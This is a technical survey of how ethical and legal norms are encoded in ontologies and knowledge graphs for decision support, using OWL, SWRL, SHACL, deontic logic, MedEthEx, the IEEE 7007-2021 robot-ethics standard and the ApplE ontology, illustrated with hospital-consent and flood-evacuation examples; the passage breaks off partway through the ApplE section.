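# Ontologies and knowledge graphs for building ethical constraints into AI decision support

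## Ontologies, norms and decision support

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, written in a language that a program can process. A norm is a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or screens options for the person or system making the decision. Since the 2000s, researchers have written ethical and legal norms in the vocabulary of an ontology so that a decision-support system can apply the norms, explain them, or refuse options that breach them. How well this works depends a good deal on the logic of the languages used. A single hospital rule illustrates most of the difficulties.

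### What an ontology contains

Ławrynowicz (2023), in *A Knowledge Engineering Primer*, repeats Thomas Gruber's definition of an ontology as a "formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization of a domain of interest". Formal means that a machine can interpret it, and explicit means that it defines every concept and relation clearly. Shared means that it reflects some consensus in a community rather than one person's view, and such consensus is harder to reach about right and wrong than about blood tests.

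Suppose a hospital builds an ontology to describe how it shares patients' records. Its classes, or sets of things, would be Patient, Record, Organisation, Consent and Disclosure (the act of sending a record out). Its relations would link one thing to another. For example, recordOf links a record to a patient, and sentTo links a disclosure to an organisation. Its individuals would be particular members of the classes, such as a patient named Anna and her record, record-5. Its axioms would be statements that its developers take to be true throughout the domain, such as that every disclosure shares at least one record, or that nothing is both a patient and an organisation.

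An act needs its own name because of how RDF, the Resource Description Framework, stores facts. RDF is the usual data format for this kind of work, and it stores every fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object. A triple can link only two things, but sending a record involves a record, a sender and a recipient. Ławrynowicz solves the same problem for a purchase, which has a buyer, a seller, a product and a quantity, by creating an individual for the purchase and linking each participant to it. The hospital can likewise create an individual named disclosure-17, which shares record-5 and has an insurance company as its recipient.

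A knowledge graph is a set of facts in the form of labelled links between entities. People use the term loosely, and the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) collects competing definitions. One covers any knowledge base with the structure of a graph. Under a stricter one, the graph must mainly describe real-world entities, have a schema that defines their classes, allow any entity in principle to link to any other, and cover several subject areas. An ontology without individuals would not meet the stricter definition, nor would a hospital's graph of disclosures, because it covers only one subject. Ławrynowicz distinguishes ontologies from knowledge graphs by emphasis. The ontology serves as a schema and is usually a small part of the whole, while the graph consists mostly of data and can be huge. In the hospital, the five classes and their axioms are the ontology, and last year's ten thousand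 disclosures make up most of the knowledge graph.

The size of a knowledge graph also affects how inference is done. Ławrynowicz notes that inference over large knowledge graphs often relies on statistics, for example to predict links that are probably missing. This may be good enough for recommending a film, but a hospital could hardly act on a consent that a model had predicted. Knowledge graphs that include norms therefore tend to rely more on strict logic.

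### One rule in three languages

The hospital's rule is that it must not share a patient's record with an outside organisation without the patient's consent.

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its main form rests on description logic, a part of first-order logic in which a program can always settle, in finite time, whether a statement follows from others. Such a program is a reasoner. An author might write the rule in OWL as two axioms:

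```
UnconsentedDisclosure  ≡  Disclosure ⊓ ¬∃hasConsent.Consent
UnconsentedDisclosure  ⊑  ForbiddenAct
```

An unconsented disclosure is a disclosure without consent, and every unconsented disclosure is a forbidden act. The graph contains disclosure-17 but no hasConsent link for it. The reasoner does not classify this disclosure as forbidden, though a newcomer would expect it to.

The reason is the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. A model of a knowledge base KB is any state of affairs in which every statement in KB is true, and M(KB) is the set of all its models. A conclusion α follows from KB exactly when it is true in all of them, that is, when M(KB) ⊆ M(α). The hospital's data have at least two models, one in which Anna never consented and one in which she signed a form that nobody has entered yet. Disclosure-17 lacks consent only in the first,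 so the reasoner cannot conclude that it is forbidden. Ławrynowicz's example is a table of foods and their allergens. A query that treats the table as complete returns cream and soy sauce as gluten-free because the table lists no gluten for them, although both may contain it. An OWL reasoner would return neither until someone stated that they contain no gluten. The hospital would likewise have to state explicitly that disclosure-17 has no consent.

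An author might try to require consent with the axiom Disclosure ⊑ ∃hasConsent.Consent, "every disclosure has a consent". This makes the problem worse, because an OWL axiom describes what is the case, not what ought to be. The reasoner therefore infers that disclosure-17 has a consent, though nobody knows which one. If a clerk then records that there is none, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent, even though what happened in the hospital was a broken rule and not a logical contradiction.

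SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, adds if-then rules to an OWL ontology. As Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, point out, it has been a proposal since 2004 and never became a W3C recommendation, though reasoners for it are publicly available. A SWRL rule for the hospital could read:

```
Disclosure(?d) ∧ shares(?d, ?r) ∧ recordOf(?r, ?p) ∧ refuses(?p, ?d)
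    → ForbiddenAct(?d)
```

A SWRL rule can state that if d is a disclosure of record r, r is the record of patient p, and p refuses d, then d is forbidden. Using p twice ensures that the patient who refuses is the one whose record would be disclosed. OWL class expressions cannot in general require two chains of links to lead to the same individual. SWRL keeps the open-world assumption, however, and cannot express "if no consent is on file", so the rule must depend on a positive fact, the patient's refusal.

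SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, does a different job, that of checking data. W3C, which made it a Recommendation in 2017, describes two inputs: a data graph, and a shapes graph that contains the conditions. In W3C's introductory example a person may have at most one social security number. Bob has two, and the validation report lists Bob, the property and the broken constraint. The hospital's shape needs a minimum where W3C's example has a maximum:

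```
ex:DisclosureShape
    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:Disclosure ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:hasConsent ;
        sh:class ex:Consent ;
        sh:minCount 1
    ] .
```

The processor collects every disclosure, counts its consents, finds none for disclosure-17 and reports a violation. It can do so because SHACL works under the closed-world assumption, so the check treats anything missing from the graph as nonexistent (Bonino, 2022, *Shapes Constraint Language*). The 2017 version of SHACL is still in force, since W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) was a working draft in January 2026.

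| On file for disclosure-17 | OWL with the SWRL rule | SHACL shape |
|---|---|---|
| A consent | Has consent; no prohibition follows | Passes |
| Nothing | No conclusion either way | Violation: no consent |
| Anna's refusal, no consent | Forbidden | Violation: no consent |

The SHACL report shows that data is missing, and it is the same whether Anna refused or a signed form was never entered. OWL and SWRL distinguish a refusal from a missing answer but leave the second case undecided. A program that mistakenly treats "no prohibition derived" as permission would send the record in the middle row.

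The two approaches can work together, since W3C allows a SHACL processor to run on a graph to which a reasoner has already added its conclusions. But running the reasoner first can hide missing records. If the hospital had kept the axiom that every disclosure has a consent, and its software had written the inferred consent into the graph, the check would have passed.

Names can also cause errors, because OWL does not assume that different names refer to different things. In Ławrynowicz's example, a child may have only one father, the data list both Jan and Marcin, and the reasoner infers that Jan and Marcin are the same man. Suppose a clerk files record-5 under both Anna and Maria, and an axiom allows each record only one patient. The reasoner reports no error and treats the two women as the same person, so Maria's refusal counts as Anna's. A SHACL shape with a maximum of one patient per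 record would catch the mistake, as would an explicit statement that Anna and Maria are different people.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The class name ForbiddenAct in the hospital's ontology is only a label. A reasoner would draw the same inferences if the class were called BlueThing. The ontology's developers have to define what "forbidden" means by writing axioms, and they usually base these on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. G. H. von Wright published the first workable system of deontic logic in 1951.

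An obligation requires an action, a prohibition rules it out, and a permission allows it without requiring it. In the standard system, each can be defined in terms of the others. If O means "obligatory", an action A is forbidden when O(¬A) holds and permitted when it does not. The hospital is obliged not to send Anna's record without her consent, which is the same as being forbidden to send it without her consent. Once she consents, the hospital is permitted to send the record but may still decline.

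Standard deontic logic also contains the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so O(A) and O(¬A) contradict each other. Robaldo and Pozzato object with the example of a building that has a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, where one rule obliges people to leave and another obliges them to stay. People there must break one of the rules, which is unfortunate but not illogical, so they call this a conflict and reserve the word "contradiction" for statements that cannot be true together. A prohibition can also conflict with a permission, but then only one choice breaks a rule. If leaving is both forbidden and permitted, someone who leaves violates the prohibition, while someone who stays violates nothing. Robaldo and Pozzato also want software to represent impossibility, as when a parking meter accepts only cash and a new law forbids paying in cash.

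A hospital's ontology may declare ForbiddenAct and ObligatoryAct disjoint. If a public-health law obliges the hospital to report an infection that a patient wants to keep private, the report belongs to both classes and the knowledge base becomes inconsistent. Every statement follows from an inconsistent knowledge base, including that every disclosure is permitted.

Exceptions cause a related problem because inference in OWL is monotonic, which means that adding a fact never withdraws a conclusion. A conclusion must be true in every model of the knowledge base, and a new statement β can only rule models out, so M(KB ∪ {β}) ⊆ M(KB) and every earlier conclusion still holds. Suppose the hospital has established that a disclosure lacks consent, and the reasoner has classified it as forbidden. The hospital then learns that the patient is unconscious and another hospital needs her list of allergies.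 A clerk cannot remove the prohibition by adding facts. The ontology's developers have to rewrite the axiom so that it covers only unconsented disclosures that are not emergencies. Under the open-world assumption, someone must then assert for each ordinary disclosure that it is not an emergency.

Ethical rules, as Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, put it, are default rules, which tolerate exceptions, and they use a non-monotonic language for that reason. In answer set programming, the language they chose, a condition with "not" in front of it holds when the program can safely assume that the fact is false. The hospital's rule would take one line:

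```
forbidden(D) ← disclosure(D), not consented(D), not emergency(D)
```

The disclosure counts as forbidden until someone records consent or an emergency. Similarly, a SHACL check stops reporting a violation once the missing consent is added to the graph.

Several authors have tried to get this behaviour from W3C's languages. *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) proposes writing obligations and permissions as SHACL shapes, and constitutive rules, which define what counts as what, as SHACL rules. The rules run in a fixed order, so a later rule can fill in a default value only where an earlier one has left it empty. Other norms need arithmetic or dates, such as a rule that consent lapses after a year. Robaldo and Pozzato report that SPARQL, the query language for RDF, supports these, but OWL does not. Defeasible norms, which a stronger norm or an exception can override,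 and compensatory norms, which arise from a violation and repair it, are also hard to express in all of these languages.

### Where a norm can act

An encoded norm can enter a decision at different points. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) describes decisions as a cycle in which someone frames the problem, forms options, establishes preferences over them and commits to one, for reasons that a later decision may reopen.

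A design requirement takes effect before any such cycle starts. For example, developers read the hospital's rule and build an export form that cannot be submitted without a consent number. The running program may then contain no representation of the rule itself. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, is safe by design but contains no ethics as such, whereas an explicit agent has normative premises in its program or its reasoning.

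A filter removes options that would violate a norm. If the system finds that disclosure-17 has no consent, it removes "send" from the clerk's screen. This leaves nothing to the clerk's judgement, but a filter can remove only options the system represents, so the clerk may still print the record and send it by post. Fox and colleagues criticise classical decision theories for treating a decision as a choice among predefined options, and the same criticism applies to filters.

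An advisory system tries to influence the user's preferences by warning them, but leaves the decision to them. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the best-known early example, MedEthEx. It was built for a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user answers questions about the case, and the program turns the answers into scores between −2 and +2 for three duties: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. If a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, accepting the refusal scores −2 on preventing harm and +2 on respecting autonomy. The ethicists' verdict in this case is to accept the refusal.

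MedEthEx learned a relation, supersedes(Action1, Action2), from cases with known verdicts. The relation is true when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2. Dyoub and colleagues describe the system as picking the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties, but its builders say they rejected linear weights as too crude to capture how duties relate.

Anderson and colleagues give practical reasons for starting with a machine that advises rather than one that acts. An adviser can serve a small group in a limited set of circumstances, the public will accept it more readily, people can supply the data it needs, and it can hand back to them the cases on which ethicists disagree.

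Explanation comes after a decision has been made. If an auditor asks why the hospital sent a record or refused to, the system returns the rule and the facts that met or failed its conditions. A SHACL validation report already has roughly this form. Explanation cannot change the decision it explains, but people who expect an audit may decide differently next time.

### Levels of evidence

Evidence that an encoded norm "works" can vary widely in strength. The easiest to obtain is logical consistency. A reasoner can check automatically that an ontology has at least one model and that every class can have members. This check catches real errors, but the hospital's ontology would still pass if its author had mistakenly forbidden all disclosures with consent.

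Output agreement is how often a system's verdict matches that of human experts on test cases. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on only four of 18 possible cases, plus four counter-examples made by swapping the actions, and report that the learned principle covered the remaining cases. However, the correct answers came from the published intuitions of two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist, and the team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than elsewhere. Before MedEthEx compares two actions, somebody must also judge how serious the harm is and whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and much of the ethical difficulty lies in those judgements.

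Decision effect is the measured difference between the decisions people or systems make with the encoded norm and those they make without it. The hospital could measure it by showing the consent warning to a random half of its clerks and comparing the two groups' disclosures. High output agreement does not guarantee a decision effect, because the clerks might already know the rule or dismiss correct warnings.

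The most demanding level is the effect on outcomes, meaning what happens to the people the norm is meant to protect. Relevant outcomes include fewer leaks of private records and harm caused by delay. A filter that blocked every disclosure without consent on file would have a large effect on decisions, but it might still harm an unconscious patient whose new doctors needed to know about her allergies.

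Much of the literature does not include a running system. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and they included any system described in enough detail for someone else to build it.

### Machine ethics before the shared vocabularies

Machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines some capacity for ethical behaviour, produced its first working programs in the 2000s. Bruce McLaren's case-based program SIROCCO retrieved past cases similar to a new problem in engineering ethics, along with the relevant provisions of a professional code, and left the verdict to the user. The Andersons and Armen began with a single principle in JEREMY, which multiplied each person's expected pleasure or displeasure, from −2 to +2, by its likelihood and added up the results. They moved on from it because such sums can justify killing one person to save five. MedEthEx followed,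 then EthEl, which reminded elderly patients to take their medication, and by 2014 GenEth, which derived principles for several domains. Each program had its own vocabulary, so a duty in MedEthEx had no counterpart in SIROCCO's engineering cases, and nobody could easily move a norm between the two or compare their results. Such systems are hard even to classify. Two philosophers and a computer scientist working on Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey could not agree, even after several rounds, which ethical theory four of the papers implemented. Legal informatics had a similar problem, and Robaldo and Pozzato cite the need for a common conceptualization of norms for comparing legal reasoners. Some researchers concluded that the vocabulary should come before the programs, and in robotics that view led to a formal standard, IEEE 7007-2021.

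## IEEE 7007-2021, a standard vocabulary for robot ethics

IEEE 7007-2021 is a set of five ontologies for describing robots and automated systems whose behaviour must respect ethical norms. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, started the project in 2017 and published the standard in November 2021. In *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) call it the first industry standard to organise robot ethics, and related subjects such as privacy and accountability, into ontologies.

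The project grew out of a 2016 IEEE initiative that asked experts from many fields to recommend ethical principles for AI. Such recommendations are usually written in prose. Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, point out that this standard also has a formal notation, so developers can build software on it and policymakers can draw on it. IEEE (2021) also suggests using the standard as a reference list of terms for people from different professions. For example, an engineer may call a faulty sensor "responsible" for an accident, while a lawyer reserves the word for a person or company that must answer for it.

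### The five ontologies

IEEE's *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2021) is 119 pages long. Its binding content consists mainly of axioms in the Common Logic Interchange Format (CLIF), a notation for first-order logic, with plain-language definitions and diagrams to help readers. The ontologies define classes and relations but contain no individuals, and they assume no particular software. A developer extends them with the classes of one application, such as flood rescue, then translates the result into the language the robot's software uses.

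The top-level ontology contains the most general terms. It separates physical things, which exist in space and time, from abstract ones such as descriptions. For example, an evacuation is physical and the plan for it is abstract. A situation is a part of reality that an agent can perceive, and an agent may be a person or a robot. Prestes and colleagues kept this ontology small because they intend it only to complete the definitions in the other four.

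The ontology of norms and ethical principles describes how agents should act. Its main classes are norms, ethical theories, plans and actions, and others cover an agent's role and the rationale behind an action. When an elderly person refuses medicine, a home-care robot might accept the refusal and record the principle of autonomy as its rationale. MedEthEx was designed to determine whether to accept such a refusal, whereas the standard only supplies terms for recording the reason after the choice has been made by other means.

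The data privacy ontology defines personal data to include any digital file that encodes information about someone. In an example from Houghtaling and colleagues, John emails a PDF of his medical record to a hospital that is admitting him. The PDF is personal data, the hospital is the controller, the email is a personal data transaction, and the admission is a data access process. A three-way relation named "consents to" represents John's consent. The working group drew on privacy laws from around the world but kept the terms general because it expected those laws to change. A notice in the standard makes users responsible for keeping up with them.

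The transparency and accountability ontology describes explanations. Suppose a head nurse asks a delivery robot why a patient's medicine is late. The robot selects an explanation plan, which sets out what to explain and how, based on who is asking and what worries them. The robot can draw on data about itself and its work, such as a record that another nurse cancelled the order, or on data about the outside world, such as the medicine being unavailable. It can also give the provenance of these data by pointing to the nurses' logs or the inventory files. The same terms apply to a human designer who must explain a robot's behaviour to a regulator.

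The last ontology, on violation management, covers the detection of broken norms and the assignment of responsibility for them.

### From a situation to an action

The ontology of norms describes a general process that leads from what an agent perceives to what it does. A care robot at medication time can illustrate it:

1. The robot perceives its surroundings as a situation. The patient has just pushed the tablet away.
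2. The robot consults its repertoire of plans, which might include offering the tablet again, calling a nurse, and hiding the tablet in food.
3. The robot's plans subscribe to an ethical theory, such as a theory of medical duty, and this theory prescribes norms. One of them might forbid deceiving a patient.
4. The robot selects a plan that suits the situation and whose actions satisfy the norms. It cannot select the plan of hiding the tablet, so it calls a nurse.
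5. The robot carries out the actions in the plan.

An ethical norm can apply at two points in this process. Developers may leave the deceptive plan out of the robot's repertoire, which makes the norm a design requirement, or the robot may reject the plan when it checks the plan's actions, which makes the norm a filter. The standard's terms can describe both designs. Norms may depend on the social group around the agent, since a family and a business follow different rules.

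Houghtaling and colleagues apply the same description to an industrial robot that stops as soon as it detects movement nearby. In their view, its programmers have constrained its plans with a simple duty-based ethics, even though the robot never reasons about duties. The description would also fit an automatic door that stops when a foot is in the way. A manufacturer can therefore describe a robot in these terms even if the robot cannot reason about norms.

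### The flood-response example

Houghtaling and colleagues work through one application, which they adapted from earlier research on agents that follow norms. A robot assists human teams during floods by recommending plans and actions, and two norms limit what it may recommend. The team is obliged to deploy emergency services to an area at high risk of flooding and forbidden to evacuate people into an unsafe area. The norms do not conflict, because one concerns where rescuers go and the other where residents go.

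The developer first extends the standard with subclasses for the application. For instance, the emergency robot's plans become a subclass of the standard's agent plans. The developer then adds individuals and facts. In the published example, these include an area named wobegon, which lies inside a larger area named area1, and the fact that wobegon is at high risk. The obligation to send emergency services depends on facts of this kind.

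Each norm also needs a SWRL rule. With its names simplified, the prohibition has roughly this form:

```
Area(?a) ∧ hasProperty(?a, unsafe)
  ∧ AgentAction(?e) ∧ label(?e, "evac the area") ∧ destination(?e, ?a)
  ∧ ProhibitionNorm(?n) ∧ label(?n, "safe evacuation") ∧ constrains(?n, ?e)
    → state(?n, activated) ∧ state(?e, disabled)
```

Suppose the team considers moving Wobegon's residents to a sports hall. The knowledge base contains an action, evac-1, with the hall as its destination, and records that the safe-evacuation norm constrains evac-1. The rule has no effect until a firefighter reports water in the hall and someone enters the fact that the hall is unsafe. The reasoner can then match the rule's variables a, e and n to the hall, evac-1 and the norm. Every condition now holds, so the reasoner adds the facts that the norm is activated and evac-1 is disabled.

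Each pair of origin and destination needs its own action. If evac-1 stood for evacuating Wobegon in general, with both the sports hall and a dry school as destinations, water in the hall would also disable evacuation to the school. A region with 20 districts and ten shelters would therefore need 200 actions, each linked to every norm that constrains it, and a program would have to generate and update these links. The norm is a single individual, so its "activated" state does not show which evacuation triggered it.

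### What the programmer must still supply

The ontology does not define "unsafe", so someone must decide whether, for example, ten centimetres of water make a hall unsafe, and then connect sensors or human reports to the knowledge base. The rule disables evacuation to a hall only when the hall is known to be unsafe. Under the open-world assumption, the safety of a hall that nobody has inspected is unknown, so the rule leaves evacuation to it enabled.

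The word "disabled" has no effect by itself either. The reasoner adds a fact to the knowledge base, and the robot's planner must check for this fact and withdraw the recommendation. If the programmer forgets to program the planner to do this, the robot will keep recommending the hall even though the reasoner has correctly derived the prohibition.

The planner also needs a rule for when the prohibition rules out every option. Neither norm requires anyone to evacuate residents, so if all the shelters are unsafe, the team can satisfy both norms by sending rescuers and leaving the residents at home. This may be sensible when the water is shallow, but it could be fatal when the houses are about to be submerged.

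### Adding an exception

Suppose Wobegon's houses will soon be under water and the only building within reach is the sports hall, whose ground floor is flooded. The coordinator authorises the evacuation, and someone adds the fact that evac-1 has authorisation. The hall is still unsafe, so all the rule's conditions still hold. Inference in OWL and SWRL is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact cannot remove a conclusion, so evac-1 stays disabled.

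The developer might add a rule that gives every authorised action the state "enabled". The reasoner would then derive that evac-1 is both enabled and disabled, and the planner would have to choose between them. An axiom that allows each action only one state would not help, because the reasoner would merge "enabled" and "disabled" into one state, as it merged Anna and Maria. If the developer had declared the two states different, the reasoner would find the knowledge base inconsistent.

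A safer repair is to limit the prohibition to evacuations without authorisation. As with the hospital's emergencies, someone must then assert that each ordinary evacuation has no authorisation. If they forget, the prohibition does not apply and the robot may recommend an unsafe building. The developer could instead have the planner check for authorisation before it applies the label. Part of the norm would then be in ordinary program code, where the reasoner can neither check it nor use it in an explanation.

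The standard has a class for ethical dilemmas, which covers cases where norms conflict over an action or where no option is clearly acceptable. A developer could use it to record the coordinator's problem, but this would not determine which norm should take precedence. The flood example does not use a language for defeasible norms, which would let an exception override a rule directly.

Once the water recedes, someone removes the fact that the hall is unsafe and runs the reasoner again. The conclusion that evac-1 is disabled then no longer follows. This works only if the software has not saved that conclusion as a separate fact.

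### Why the OWL version is weaker

The standard's axioms are in first-order logic, but many of the developers who might use them know OWL. Houghtaling and colleagues therefore mapped the ontologies to OWL, and reported in 2023 that an approximate version was complete for all of them and would be released later. They found equivalents for the classes and relations, but not for all the axioms, because OWL is less expressive than first-order logic.

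OWL is deliberately less expressive than full first-order logic, because no program can always determine whether one first-order statement follows from others. For example, OWL cannot directly express a relation among three things, such as John's consent. A translator has to turn the consent into an individual, as the hospital did with disclosure-17, which changes the form of the statement but can keep most of its content.

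Other axioms have no general equivalent. An invented example in the standard's terms is the requirement that an agent select plans only from a repertoire that is subject to some ethical theory to which the agent itself subscribes:

```
∀a ∀r ( selectsPlansFrom(a, r) →
        ∃t ( EthicalTheory(t) ∧ subscribesTo(a, t) ∧ constrains(t, r) ) )
```

For every agent and every repertoire it selects from, there must be a theory that the agent accepts and that constrains the repertoire. OWL can require every agent to subscribe to some theory and every repertoire to be subject to some theory, but it cannot in general require these to be the same theory. A care robot that subscribed to medical duty but took its plans from a repertoire based on minimising costs would satisfy the OWL version and still violate the original requirement. SWRL does not solve this, because a SWRL rule can draw conclusions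 only about individuals that already match its conditions and cannot assert that some unnamed theory exists.

Removing or weakening axioms cannot rule out any models, so every model of the standard's knowledge base KB is also a model of its approximate translation KB′, or M(KB) ⊆ M(KB′). Anything the OWL reasoner derives from the translation therefore also follows from the standard. But the reasoner may miss some of the standard's consequences, and it may accept as consistent a robot's knowledge base that contradicts the CLIF axioms. Passing the OWL check alone does not show that the robot's knowledge base conforms to the standard.

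### Who can be responsible for a violation

In the violation management ontology, an ethical behaviour monitor detects violations. The monitor may be a person, another robot or a component of the robot itself. An agent or agency with authority then ascribes responsibility for the violation and must justify the decision on one or more grounds, such as the circumstances, the causes of the violation, and the duties and accountability of those involved. Accountability depends on factors such as an agent's knowledge, intentions, capabilities and role. If the violated norm is a legal one, a sanction may follow.

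For example, Houghtaling and colleagues describe a care robot that fails to give a user medicine on time. A human operator acting as the monitor might find that the robot has violated the duty not to harm. The authority might hold the company that designed the robot responsible because an incorrectly assembled part caused the malfunction. Or it might divide responsibility between the designers and the people who delivered and configured the robot.

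The axioms do not allow the authority to blame the robot alone. Houghtaling and colleagues give legal and moral reasons for this. In law, an autonomous system has no legal personality, so it cannot sue, be sued or be punished. Companies do have legal personality, but only because humans work within them and represent them, which is not true of a robot operating by itself. The moral reasons are that such a system cannot tell right from wrong, nobody can wrong it, and no sanction against it would be effective. Houghtaling and colleagues add that people design, develop and deploy every autonomous system, so there will always be existing people or companies to whom the harm can be attributed.

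The legal reasons describe current law, which a legislature could change. The moral reasons rest on a view of moral agency that some philosophers dispute, and a developer who rejects it cannot express the alternative without contradicting the standard's axioms. The final argument is weaker than it looks, because people can take part in making a robot without being at fault for the harm it causes. If nobody could have foreseen the harm and everyone involved took reasonable care, an authority may find no good grounds for blaming any of them, though blaming the robot would still be odd.

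The one exception, according to Prestes and colleagues, is that an autonomous system can share responsibility for a violation if it belongs to a team under human direction and its action caused the violation. This applies only to certain violations of ethical norms, never to legal ones. The flood robot works in such a team. If residents drown because it recommended a flooded hall, an authority could assign it part of the ethical responsibility, but only humans or companies could bear the legal responsibility. Given the argument that sanctions against the robot are useless, it is unclear what its share would amount to. Perhaps assigning it a share would mainly help investigators identify which part of the team needs repair.

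### A vocabulary without norms

Houghtaling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard prescribes no specific norms or ethical theories and does not define how to implement a system. A manufacturer could therefore use the standard's terms to describe a flood robot that never recommends an unsafe shelter, or one that recommends the cheapest shelter whatever its condition. Buyers can learn little about how a robot will behave from the fact that its manufacturer uses those terms.

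The authors reply that the field is still young and that norms, technology and regulation will change. A fixed list of norms would also have to suit countries with different laws. They see a shared vocabulary as useful because it would let people ask the same questions about any system, such as which norms a plan had to satisfy, which data went into an explanation, or who was responsible for a violation. An investigator could use the records of both flood robots to answer such questions and find that the cheaper one had no norm about safe shelters. SIROCCO and MedEthEx had no vocabulary in common, so the investigator would first have had to work out what each program's terms meant.

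This benefit is real but limited, because the standard defines "norm", "plan" and "violation" but leaves each developer to define "unsafe". Two cities might pool their flood data under the same classes and still disagree about which shelters were unsafe, and comparing their violations would then mean little. The standard is also not quite as neutral as the objection supposes, since its axioms about responsibility commit every user to a particular ethical position.

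### Applications and revisions

Houghtaling and colleagues expected deployed applications to provide better validation of the ontologies. The flood example cannot provide it because it shows how to write down the norms but does not compare a team's decisions with and without the robot's advice.

*Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, Santos dos Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for factories based on IEEE 7007-2021. Edson Prestes, who chaired the standard's working group, is a co-author.

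In *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, a workshop paper from December 2025, Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti present a design for robots that help people in Italy recover from a stroke at home, with therapists supervising some sessions remotely. The authors align their classes with the standard's and reuse its account of explanations, in which an agent is accountable for what it tells a particular audience. They had to supply the norms themselves, from European data protection law down to the rules of individual devices, and they rank these so that a clinical protocol cannot override binding law.

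Their design also deals with missing information, which the flood rule ignores. In one scenario, a session with only a family caregiver present requires video, but the patient's file contains no consent to video. An OWL reasoner classifies the session as requiring video. A SHACL check then reports that the consent is missing, and the software adds this result to the knowledge base as a fact. A SWRL rule uses that fact to prohibit the session. The software repeats the process whenever the data change. For example, if it has blocked a balance exercise because no fall-prevention briefing is on record, the exercise becomes available once someone records the briefing. A flood robot could use the same method to block evacuations to buildings that nobody has inspected.

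Borboni and colleagues illustrate the design with four scenarios of this kind. The scenarios show what the rules should conclude, but they do not measure how therapists or patients behave when the software blocks a session. Borboni and colleagues also mention the work of keeping the rules up to date and the differences between jurisdictions, both of which would grow if the system spread beyond Italy.

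The standard has not changed since 2021, and IEEE lists it as active. IEEE has authorised the same working group to develop a companion standard, P7007.1, which will add terms for classifying the risks of AI systems, including software that does not control a robot. Its definitions are to remain compatible with those of IEEE 7007-2021.

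## ApplE, an ontology that classifies actions as right or wrong

IEEE 7007-2021 supplies terms for norms, plans and violations but leaves all moral judgments to its users. ApplE, an ontology of applied ethics, includes rules that label an action morally right, wrong or grey. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) present it as a resource for medicine, business, education and environmental policy. They want software built on it to be what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, one with ethical premises in its program.

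ApplE evaluates actions but does not specify what anyone must do about them, because its glossary has no terms for obligation or permission. Classifying an action as "morally wrong" therefore does not prohibit it. A program that used ApplE to screen options would need a separate instruction to drop the wrong ones, just as the flood robot's planner had to look for the word "disabled".

### Earlier ethics ontologies

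Most of the earlier ontologies that Aijaz and colleagues review do not evaluate actions. One by Lewis and colleagues organises the content of policies and regulations on trustworthy AI. Vázquez-Flores, Montiel-Ponsoda and Poveda-Villalón (2022) built another to assess the ethics of emerging technologies, ideally during research and development. Guizzardi and colleagues cover ethical requirements for systems not yet built, and the Common Ontology of Value and Risk, by Sales and colleagues, relates value and risk to agents and events. A hospital might use these ontologies to think about whether to buy a prescribing program, but they would not help it decide whether a particular prescription was wrong.

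DeBellis's 2018 ontology is closer to ApplE in purpose. It implements universal moral grammar, the hypothesis that all people share an underlying set of moral rules, much as some linguists believe they share an underlying grammar. Aijaz and colleagues consider this premise more philosophical than practical, because it leaves out the situational details that applied ethics depends on. They also stress how much moral philosophers disagree. Kant, for example, would condemn a killing whatever the context, while the classical utilitarians would allow it if it saved more lives than it took. If everyone did share the same moral rules, an ontology's developers could try to discover them and write them down. Without this premise, ApplE's developers need some other justification for the numbers in their rules.

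Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, takes a different approach with the Deontic Cognitive Event Ontology, whose four parts cover events and actions; knowledge and beliefs; desires and intentions; and the obligations and prohibitions that limit what an agent does. Vacura keeps the content of each agent's mental states in a separate graph, so agents can hold contradictory beliefs without making the whole knowledge base inconsistent. His case study is the navigation of an autonomous vehicle, which has to allow for a human driver who signals right and then turns left. Aijaz and colleagues object that the ontology deals mainly with constraints on a system and does not evaluate an action broadly. However, Vacura's ontology can represent a false belief, while ApplE's glossary has no term for belief.

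Another option is to keep rival theories separate. *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ontology for AI systems that take human values into account. Its documentation page, *vae ontology*, lists modules that share a core but represent different published theories of how to align a system with values, so a developer can choose one theory without accepting the others. ApplE also represents several ethical theories, but its rule for wrong actions combines considerations from all of them into one number.

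### The two modules

ApplE's first module describes ethical theory. Its most general class, Ethics, has three subclasses. Metaethics is the study of what morality is, normative ethics is the study of what makes actions right or wrong in general, and applied ethics is the study of ethics in particular fields such as medicine or business. Each applied field has its own philosophies and issues. Environmental ethics, for example, includes deep ecology, which ApplE links to the issue of deforestation. The module also contains ethical principles, which an action can uphold or violate. Lying violates transparency, and stealing violates nonmaleficence, the principle of doing no harm.

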